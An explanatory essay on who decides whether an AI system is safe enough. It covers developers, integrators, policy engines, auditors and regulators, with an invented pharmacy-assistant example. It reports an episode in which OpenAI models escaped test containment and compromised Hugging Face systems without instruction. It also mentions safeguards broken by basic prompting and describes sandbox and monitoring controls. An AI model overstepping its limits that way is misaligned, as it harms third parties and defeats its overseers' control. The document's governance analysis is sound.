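# Who decides whether an AI system is safe enough: developers, policy engines, auditors, integrators and regulators

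## What it means to judge an AI system safe enough

A safety judgment about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a decision about whether its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, is acceptable for a given use. Risk managers also call this decision risk acceptance. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines residual risk in essentially the same way. Since safeguards almost never reduce risk to zero, anyone who puts an AI system into use accepts some residual risk, whether or not they write the decision down.

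Finding out who makes that decision can be difficult. An AI system usually passes through several organisations and tools before it reaches the people it affects, and each of them checks or constrains it in some way. Each such party or tool is a layer, and there are five kinds:

- The developer trains the underlying model and tests how it behaves. If the model is a general-purpose one at or near the most capable of its time, it is a frontier model.
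- The integrator builds the model into a product. The integrator may also be the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use, such as a hospital or a bank.
- The policy engine is software that allows, blocks or escalates the system's actions according to rules someone has written. It might hold a payment until a person approves it.
- The auditor is an outside party that checks claims, controls or systems against stated criteria.
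- The regulator applies legal requirements, and can usually penalise firms that fall short of them.

Each layer can work properly while the people responsible for it treat judging safety as someone else's job, and many of them say so in their own documents.

### Four activities that go by one name

Loose talk of "making sure the AI is safe" covers four activities, and they produce different things.

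Measuring an AI system establishes how often it fails, in what circumstances and with what consequences. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes the primary goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is. Assessors can then compare the result with a threshold, if somebody has set one.

Enforcing rules changes what the AI system does while it runs. A policy engine with a rule against naming drug doses blocks answers that match the rule, and it works equally well whether or not the rule is sensible.

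A conformity assessment checks a system against a written standard or a legal requirement and finds that it does or does not conform. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of audits as judging systems "according to a specific set of criteria". Assurance generally means producing and checking evidence so that others can justifiably rely on a claim about a system, but the paper uses the word for a process wider than an audit, which also examines how an organisation built the system and continues through the system's life. In both an audit and this wider process, the auditor needs criteria to start from, and the finding is only as demanding as those criteria.

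Established risk management treats deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable as a separate step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, and finally evaluates them by comparing the analysis with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and repeats the process. If the risk is acceptable, it can release the product. NIST's guidance also separates measuring risk from deciding whether the system's "development or deployment should proceed". Its *Manage* function lists four possible responses to a risk, which are mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it.

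Measuring risk, reducing it and judging whether it is acceptable overlap a little. NIST advises that what to measure depends on the purpose and audience of the evaluation, so the person who decides which test answers count as harmful is making a small value judgment. The engineer who tunes a filter makes another, since a stricter filter usually blocks more useful answers along with the harmful ones. But neither has decided whether the total remaining risk is tolerable.

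### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A pharmacy chain offers its customers an assistant, built on a developer's model, that answers questions about medicines.

In testing, the assistant gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. A policy engine stops 80% of these answers, which leaves 1 in every 10,000 conversations. Customers hold 200,000 conversations a month with the assistant, so about 20 harmful answers a month reach them.

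The auditor confirms that the tests and filters work as described, and the regulator confirms that the chain filed the right papers. Every statement in the file is true, but nobody has asked whether 20 a month is acceptable.

More testing would not have closed this gap. Suppose the figure of 1 in 2,000 came from 10 harmful answers in 20,000 test conversations. Chance alone then makes the true rate uncertain, and a standard 95% interval would put the monthly number somewhere between about 10 and 37, even if the filter stops exactly 80%. A bigger test would narrow that range. It would not settle whether 10 is too many or 37 is few enough. (There is also the possibility that real customers ask different things from testers; NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real settings.)

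### Why the judgment does not follow from the other three

The judgment depends partly on facts that are not in the test report, the filter log or the audit. The first is how the system will be used. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes risk as arising when someone deploys a system for a specific question or decision, not as an attribute of the system itself. The risk then depends on how much weight the system's output carries against other evidence and on what follows if the output is wrong, including whether anyone would notice the error in time. An assistant whose drafts a pharmacist reads before sending poses a different risk from one that replies directly to a parent at midnight, even though the model and its error rate are the same. As NIST points out, developers often will not know which of these uses their system will serve.

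Whether a system is safe enough also depends on how many people face the risk and who they are. The same assistant would let through about one harmful answer every five months at a single shop with 2,000 conversations a month, but 240 a year across the chain. A low rate is therefore not automatically acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots whose argument applies more widely, holds that likelihood and severity are central but insufficient. It argues that an assessor should also consider how many people the system could harm, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether many minor risks could add up to a serious one. On this account, a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair, but a low probability does not make a catastrophic harm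 acceptable. For example, twenty answers that double a child's dose are worse than twenty that send someone on a wasted trip to the shop.

A system's benefits and the alternatives to it can reverse the judgement of whether it is safe enough. NIST recommends weighing a system's risks against its benefits and considering workable alternatives that don't use AI. Suppose the chain's pharmacists, answering the same 200,000 questions a month by telephone, would give harmful advice in 1 of 5,000 calls. That would be 40 harmful answers a month, twice the assistant's 20. But if a printed leaflet would answer most of the questions with hardly any errors, the assistant's 20 looks hard to defend.

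The choice of comparison is open to dispute. Frontier developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can rise step by step to a level without anyone having approved that level.

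Two people who have all the relevant facts could still disagree about whether an AI system is safe enough, because the question is partly about values. Levy and Perl (2026) make this point in *Bounding the Black Box*, which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems. Testers compute an upper bound, *P*, on the failure rate over a defined range of inputs, and the system passes only if *P* ≤ δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. Someone has to choose δ before the system can pass or fail, because δ "cannot be inferred from system behaviour". The paper compares this choice to setting a speed limit. Driving within the limit does not guarantee anyone's safety, but society has accepted the limit and, implicitly, the deaths and injuries that come with it, because people also want to get around.

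Levy and Perl also say that a public authority should set δ and that nobody can delegate the choice to the developer. This claim does not follow from the statistics. A test's threshold must come from outside the test, but logically a company, a customer or a parliament could set it.

Judging a system safe enough also involves fairness, because a risk that is small in total may fall entirely on people who had no say in it, such as customers who cannot read the language of the warning label. Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a residual risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. They borrow a distinction between acceptance and acceptability, since a market may accept a technology simply because the people affected lack information or have no realistic alternative. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*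 (2025) likewise treats two questions as central to risk regulation: who decides which risks are acceptable, and whom those risks concern.

In some industries, a good enough standard makes a separate judgment of safety almost unnecessary, because someone made that judgment when setting the standard. US aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, and the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues also cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". With limits like these, engineers can assess much of a system's safety by calculation. Similarly, if a regulator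 had set a ceiling of five harmful answers a month for pharmacy assistants, the audit would be enough to fail the assistant, but the regulator would have already made the judgment by choosing five.

The main general frameworks for AI contain no such number. Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is judged acceptable, but neither the Act nor NIST's framework defines "acceptable", as van Lier and colleagues note. NIST writes that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it regards as highly dependent on context. Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk and tend to neglect the circumstances in which harm would happen. Someone therefore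 has to decide what level of risk is acceptable for the pharmacy, because these frameworks don't specify one.

### The evaluative owner

The evaluative owner is the named person or body that must make the safety judgment, give reasons for it and answer for it. A committee that discusses the risk but reaches no decision does not qualify, and neither does an executive who signs a form without giving reasons.

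Information security in US federal agencies offers a working model. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which is separate from its AI guidance, has an "Authorize" step in which a senior official must determine whether the security and privacy risk of operating a system is acceptable. NIST defines this person, the *authorizing official*, as having the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. The official receives a package containing the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a list of outstanding fixes. At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer holds this role. Others contribute, but the authorizing official makes the decision. For example, NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) describes the senior security officer as providing input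 on whether the risk is acceptable.

The model needs changes before it can apply to AI. It covers security and privacy, and it places the decision inside one agency whose head can appoint people and give them powers. The pharmacy's assistant involves at least two companies, and neither can give orders to the other's staff.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility: causing an event, having duties attached to a role, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. Evaluative ownership is first of all a role, and holding a role does not by itself make someone liable or blameworthy for whatever happens. The paper warns that sanctioning a role-holder who meets none of the other conditions is scapegoating. An owner who lacked the information to judge the risk, or the power to stop the system, would be badly exposed to this.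 If the chain made its chief pharmacist the owner, she would need the monthly figures and the authority to switch the assistant off. She might record that the assistant is acceptable for adult customers, because the telephone line does worse, but not for questions about infants, and that the decision should be reviewed if the count passes 30.

### The problem of many hands

The worry that nobody answers for a joint result is much older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome. In the pharmacy case, the developer did not know how the chain would use the model, the auditor worked to the agreed criteria, and the chain relied on both.

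The phrase has since come to stand for the conclusion that nobody is responsible, which Thompson rejects. In 1980 he argued for personal responsibility, based on what each official caused and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects several familiar excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be valid, because if it excused one person it would excuse each of the others too. Ignorance is no excuse when it is negligent, and an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. Anyone at the pharmacy chain could have seen this by multiplying 200,000 by 1 in 10,000. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also consider it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle whenever people act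 jointly.

Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of what its members did wrong. As a forward-looking remedy, he proposes that an organisation name particular people as overseers, who monitor its structure and answer for failing to correct it. They should be both independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it. Overseeing how an organisation works is a different job from deciding whether 20 harmful answers a month are acceptable, but an evaluative owner would face the same conflict between independence and knowledge.

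One dispute is over whether the developer, the deploying organisation, an independent auditor or a public authority should be responsible for judging that an AI system is safe enough. Another is over whether any one party needs to make that judgment, or whether several layers, each doing a limited job well, can keep risk low enough without anyone judging the overall risk.

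## What each layer says it decides and what it leaves to others

Both disputes depend partly on what the layers have already undertaken to decide. In Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, Wickey Wang describes the argument that follows when an AI product fails. The model company blames the product company for configuring the model wrongly, the product company blames the customer for deploying it wrongly, and the customer blames the team that installed it for making unrecorded changes. Wang cites no particular case, so this is only an impression. But many of the layers' licences, manuals and standards are public, and they mostly support Wang's account. Each leaves at least part of the safety judgment to someone else, though the reasons differ and some are good.

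### Limits of scope, knowledge and liability

A disclaimer can concern scope, knowledge or liability. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a state body that tests frontier models, makes all three kinds about its evaluations. On scope, it says its tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. On knowledge, it calls safety testing a young science with virtually no established standards of best practice. On liability, it gives its feedback without any warranty of accuracy and says it is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions".

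These limits have different consequences for anyone relying on the tests. Someone else can fill a gap in scope by testing what the institute left out. A gap in knowledge remains when another party takes over, and that party often knows less about the model than the previous one. A limit of liability affects, at most, who pays if something goes wrong, and gives no information about the risk.

### Developers and integrators

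Developers set out their position in usage policies, model documentation and licences. The most direct are the licences for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that offers no warranties and makes the user solely responsible for determining whether using the model is appropriate. Because the licence is written for software of any kind, it limits liability but includes no information about how the model fails. If the pharmacy chain built its assistant on such a model, the chain would be responsible under the licence for deciding whether the model is fit to answer questions about medicines.

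With commercial models the question passes through more hands. ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing for ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, compares the arrangement to the car trade:

- The model provider is the manufacturer. It secures and tests the model and sets terms for its use, which often disclaim any warranty about the accuracy of the output.
- The company that builds a product on the model is the dealership. It must keep to the provider's terms and pass them on to its own customers in language they can understand. It also adds content filters, monitoring, logs and settings.
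- The customer is the driver, who chooses the use, checks the output and is responsible for any accident caused by speeding.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because a manufacturer cannot know where its cars will go. But a new car has to meet public safety standards, and its driver has passed a test and can see the road. The pharmacy chain has no comparable standard to rely on and only a partial view of how the model will behave. Pa also expects customers to verify output and check facts, particularly in high-stakes uses. A pharmacist who reads drafts before sending them can do that, but a parent who asks the assistant about a dose at midnight mostly can't, even though the responsibility for checking has passed to them.

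Wang adds another party, the team that builds the workflow inside the customer's organisation. That team makes some of the most consequential choices, and a contract that names only "the customer" hides them.

### How a policy engine handles a request

Policy engines appear to make decisions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a payment service. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the engine works at a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's own code. This placement reduces the risk that someone who manipulates the agent can bypass the rules.

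Rules for the engine can be written in a language called Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may operate, for refunds of "$500 or less". A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks to use the refund tool. The request identifies the user, the tool and the amount.
2. The gateway intercepts the request, and the engine compares it with every rule that applies.
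3. If any "forbid" rule matches, the engine denies the request, even if another rule would permit it.
4. If no "forbid" rule matches and at least one "permit" rule does, the engine allows the request.
5. If no rule matches at all, the engine denies the request.

A $300 refund requested by John therefore goes through, and the same refund requested by anyone else does not. A request from John for exactly $500 also fails. The stated requirement allows it, but the rule AWS prints beneath the requirement permits only amounts below $500. The engine would apply this rule correctly every time, and none of the five steps could reveal that the rule differs from what its author wanted.

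Rules can also depend on earlier events in the same session, such as whether the caller has passed an identity check, or on a score from a content filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that customers could write policies that use the results of filters for harmful content and sensitive information. Customers also choose whether the engine blocks anything. According to AWS, one of the engine's two modes only logs what it would have decided, which is useful for testing.

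Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a decision engine that an application can consult at eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, including before and after each call to the model or a tool. The engine returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, or transform (for example, by removing a tracking number from an email). If the engine hits an error, the verdict is "deny". The application has to carry out the verdict.

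The engine keeps no memory between calls. Microsoft notes that the application must include any session information a policy needs in the snapshot it passes to the engine. If the application leaves out the fact that the agent has just opened a confidential file, the engine can't use that fact when it applies a rule about confidential files.

### Who writes the rule and sets the threshold

Neither company chooses its customers' limits. Microsoft expects a customer's security or compliance team to write the controls, and AWS offers a tool that helps customers turn written policies into code. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates this tool with a bank's rulebook, translated into a second rule language, Dogwood. Small choices in the examples change what the rules do:

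- The bank wants to reject any dispute form that contains a US Social Security number, but it doesn't say how sure the filter must be. The tool fills in a default, so the rule applies when the filter's confidence reaches 0.2.
- The bank limits refunds to $2,500, and the rule compares the amount with 2,500 in whatever unit the refund tool uses. If that tool counted in cents, the real limit would be $25.
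- The bank caps transfers at $50,000 in 12 hours. The engine looks only at the current session, so a customer with two sessions open could move up to that amount in each.

The first of these is a safety judgment, though a minor one. If nobody at the bank sets the confidence level, the bank is accepting the default that AWS supplied for general use.

The pharmacy chain would face the same choice. Its assistant produces about 100 harmful answers a month, and the filter stops 80 of them. Suppose the filter also blocks 4,000 harmless answers, and customers complain. The chain raises the confidence threshold, which cuts the wrongly blocked answers to 1,000 but lets 40 harmful answers through instead of 20. (These numbers are invented too.) Whoever picks the threshold decides whether letting through 3,000 more harmless answers is worth letting through 20 more harmful ones.

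Some requirements can't become rules. The bank's agent should "always act in the customer's best financial interest", but this doesn't name an action that the engine could permit or deny. The tool sets such sentences aside, and AWS suggests handling them through the agent's instructions, evaluations and training. AWS's software can check that a rule is valid code and refers to tools that exist, but it can't confirm that the rule expresses what its author meant. "That judgment stays with the person who owns the document", the AWS scientists write. They are referring only to whether the translation is faithful. The bank had to decide whether $2,500 was a sensible limit before the tool could translate it into a rule.

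Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has a similar problem. The stated purpose of its sample rule is to block emails to external recipients, but the rule blocks only addresses ending in "@example.net" and allows everything else by default. This simplification is harmless in a tutorial, but if a real company used the rule, emails to any other outside address would go through, and the log would correctly show that the engine had approved them.

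Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists a dozen things that its Agent Governance Toolkit does not do or handles imperfectly. If the rules let an agent read a customer database and post messages to Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel, because each action is allowed separately. The logs record what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what happened afterwards. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, every action goes through while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". For real use, Microsoft recommends a stricter mode in which the toolkit denies anything that a rule does not explicitly allow.

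These are mostly limits of scope, and customers can do something about them. Microsoft describes the toolkit as one layer of defence and names other tools for some of the gaps. But customers can't tell from the list how much risk remains with all the tools running.

### What a certificate attests

Companies that buy AI products often ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. Three common ones cover different things, and none is a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable.

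A SOC 2 report covers a service company's general controls, such as who can reach customer data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to AI agents, such as unauthorised actions. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The accredited bodies that certify companies against it assess the management system, not how any particular agent behaves.

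AIUC-1 comes closer to assessing the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests on the agent and then issues the certificate. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm authorised to carry out these audits, says the audit determines conformance with the standard. The standard also requires outside experts to test for harmful answers at least every three months.

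AIUC-1 leaves many decisions to the company seeking the certificate. Zeltser notes that it does not define "AI agent", so the company chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society. Under the standard, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) attached to its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026, the company draws up its own list of risks and grades their severity according to its own risk tolerance. No requirement sets a maximum rate of harmful answers.

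Under AIUC-1, before deploying a system, the company should evaluate the residual risk of the problems it has found, and a designated person should sign off with a documented rationale. The other two don't obviously provide for this. The designated person is close to being an evaluative owner. An auditor can check that the signature and rationale exist, but doesn't have to agree with the rationale for the company to conform.

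The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, ran a consultation on the use of AI by banks and other financial institutions. In its reply, AIUC wrote that the institution, not the assessor or the tool provider, decides whether a deployment falls within its risk appetite. It added that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety or shift accountability away from the institution. A bank that buys a certified agent therefore still has to decide whether the risk of deploying it is acceptable, even though someone at the vendor has already approved it.

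BSI, a certification company that audits against AIUC-1, tells customers on its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, that the certificate helps to demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC leaves the institution to judge what is "enough", but a buyer who reads only BSI's page could reasonably believe that someone else had already made that judgment.

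The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives auditors guidance consistent with AIUC's reply. It tells those examining a company that uses AI to review the company's own assessments of residual risk, including risks that its suppliers have not fully dealt with. If the company has no such assessment, the auditor reports that as a finding.

### What public bodies have said

The UK announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and that the institute would not be responsible for any release decisions. The institute would also not be a regulator. Its own text of February 2024 repeated all three points and described its work as a secondary check.

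A year after the launch, the institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, stated its limits more firmly in *Our First Year*: "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." They reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. They held the AI companies "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models" and said the tests give governments a basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

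The 2023 paper is now labelled as dating from the previous Conservative government, so it is weak evidence of current policy. Ilott and Leung's later article is stronger evidence. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and added a note about its new name to the article, which was online in June 2026 and still contains the sentence about never endorsing a model. That sentence is therefore the institute's published position, but it does not legally limit what ministers could ask the institute to do.

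The companies have accepted some of the responsibility the institute leaves to them. According to Ilott and Leung, 16 AI companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing AI risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Frontier developers also decide for themselves whether to release a model. But a promise to manage a model's risks doesn't cover every use of it, and licences like Apache 2.0 leave users to decide whether each use is suitable. The institute and the developers can therefore both be right about their own roles without anyone having judged whether the pharmacy's assistant is safe enough.

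In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 sets no risk tolerance of its own. Under the framework, organisations should follow any tolerance already set by a law, a regulator or their industry, and define a reasonable one themselves where no such guidelines exist. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings, where nobody has resolved how to specify a tolerance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework, but the changes it listed concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change, not the setting of tolerances.

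European standard-writers have not settled what the AI Act means by an acceptable residual risk either. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management*, which is meant to help companies meet regulatory requirements, obliges providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Each provider therefore has to decide what is acceptable and write it down. This is still better than having no such requirement, because outsiders can challenge a written criterion.

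### The case for a narrow, stated scope

A narrow claim that a layer can support is more honest than a broad one it can't, even if the narrowness can look like evasion. Microsoft's list of limitations, which opens with the words "Transparency is a feature", is more useful to an engineer than a promise of safe agents would be, because someone who knows that the toolkit doesn't check what an agent reads can add a tool that does.

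The UK institute's early tests support the same defence. The AI Safety Institute, working with the company Faculty AI, found that users could immediately break the safeguards of the language models it tested, using only basic prompting techniques. If the institute's job had been to declare models safe, it would have had to refuse or issue a label that an ordinary user could disprove in minutes. AIUC also argues that a test of the underlying model can't establish whether a particular bank's set-up has the right controls, and that institutions relying on the same few assessors may all become confident for the same mistaken reason. AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance, which makes its warning against relying too heavily on certificates more persuasive.

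This defence works well for limits of scope and fairly well for limits of knowledge. It does little for limits of liability, since a developer could describe a model's weaknesses in full and still accept some responsibility for them. The defence also assumes that someone will decide what each layer leaves to others, which a disclaimer can't ensure. AIUC's own proposal to the Financial Stability Board deals with this better than most. For high-risk uses, it recommends a written conclusion that names the system tested, the limits of the evidence, the residual risk and the accountable decision-maker. The auditor's claim could then stay narrow, and the reader would still know whom to ask about the rest.

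### The handovers

| Layer | What it decides | What it leaves open | To whom | Does the recipient take it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which model to release, and on what terms | Whether a given use is appropriate | Integrator or user | Partly; integrators pass many duties on to customers |
| Integrator | Product settings, filters and customer terms | Whether the output is right for the customer's purpose | Customer | A business can; a member of the public mostly cannot |
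| Policy engine | Whether a request matches the rules | Whether the rules and thresholds are right | The customer's rule-writers | Only if they review them; otherwise defaults apply |
| Auditor | Whether controls meet the criteria | Whether the residual risk is acceptable | The certified company and its buyers | AIUC-1 asks the certified company for a reasoned sign-off; buyers must still decide |
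| UK AI Security Institute | How models perform in selected tests | Whether a model is safe to release | Developers, and governments if they intervene | 16 companies have promised to assess and manage risks |
| NIST and European standard-writers | How to manage risk | How much risk is acceptable | The organisation, unless a law or regulator has set a level | The European draft obliges providers to set criteria |

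## The view that the developer should decide

Developers leave most decisions about particular uses to their customers, but they decide for themselves whether to release a model at all. On the view examined here, the main safety judgment belongs in that release decision. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies endorsed a version of this view on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

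### The case for the developer

The developer usually knows more about a model than anyone else. Its staff have the training records and earlier versions, and they can run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, describes testing the company's models for hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. A customer who receives only the finished model, with its safeguards in place, cannot repeat that test. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Trump as saying after the signing that it is "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models".

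The developer can also do more about a problem once someone finds it. If the pharmacy chain discovers that its assistant confuses adult and infant doses, the chain can add a filter or switch the assistant off. The developer can retrain the model, which may fix the fault for every other customer too. It can also refuse to release a model. With an open-weight model, that is the last chance anyone has to keep it out of use, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

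Some harm happens before anyone but the developer is involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The test had no integrator or deployer, so only OpenAI could have judged it too dangerous to run.

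Developers also profit from their models, and it seems fair that whoever profits from a risk should answer for it. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it in advance. But it is unclear how much US developers would have to pay for harm their models cause. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Until courts or legislators settle the matter, the argument from profit is more about the liability developers should have than the liability they have now.

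The developer's greater knowledge of a model is a good reason for it to supply the evidence, but doesn't show that it should make the decision. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, yet the patient decides whether the risk is worth taking. The argument from control is stronger, because a finding that a model is too dangerous is useful only if someone can act on it, and before release the developer is usually best placed to do so.

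### How OpenAI decides

For frontier models, developers already make a safety judgment, and they have published procedures for making it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks. In its April 2025 version, the procedure works like this:

1. Staff report on what the model can do and on how well its safeguards work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, both kinds of report inform the decision on deployment, and OpenAI planned to publish them with each new model.
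2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The decision is made at the third step. Everyone in the sequence works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

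The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches Critical, the company must meet the same standard during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework sets no value for what Levy and Perl call δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, so OpenAI's leaders still have to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

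OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. If it followed its own framework, its leaders must have concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, and therefore that the models were safe enough to release.

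A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

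### Safety cases and staged reviews

By August 2026 OpenAI had said that its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Hugging Face incident had shown that a decision made just before release could come too late.

OpenAI responded by proposing to move some of the judgment earlier, into training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. OpenAI called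 safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

Seven weeks later the company had introduced safety cases and a review each time a model moves closer to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages:

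- During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Frontier training runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Before OpenAI's own staff can use the model, it must pass a review. At this stage the company tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and monitors it closely.
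- Before release, the model must pass another review. The concern is now misuse and misalignment at scale, since millions of strangers will be able to use the model.

Reviewers can more easily give an honest "no" in staged reviews than in a single decision at the end, because keeping a model in research for another month is much less disruptive than cancelling a launch that customers are expecting. They also answer a narrower question at each stage. A model could be safe enough for a sealed test but not for an engineer's laptop.

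Someone still has to check a safety case for flaws and accept or reject it. OpenAI both writes the safety case and accepts it, so its value depends heavily on whether the reviewers can say no to colleagues who want to proceed.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 with a firmer rule. The company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were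 not ready, the company would reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", which again left the people deciding to judge how much risk was acceptable.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The evidence now goes into Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models, and the company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This differs from the 2023 commitment because a company is free to pause with or without a policy.

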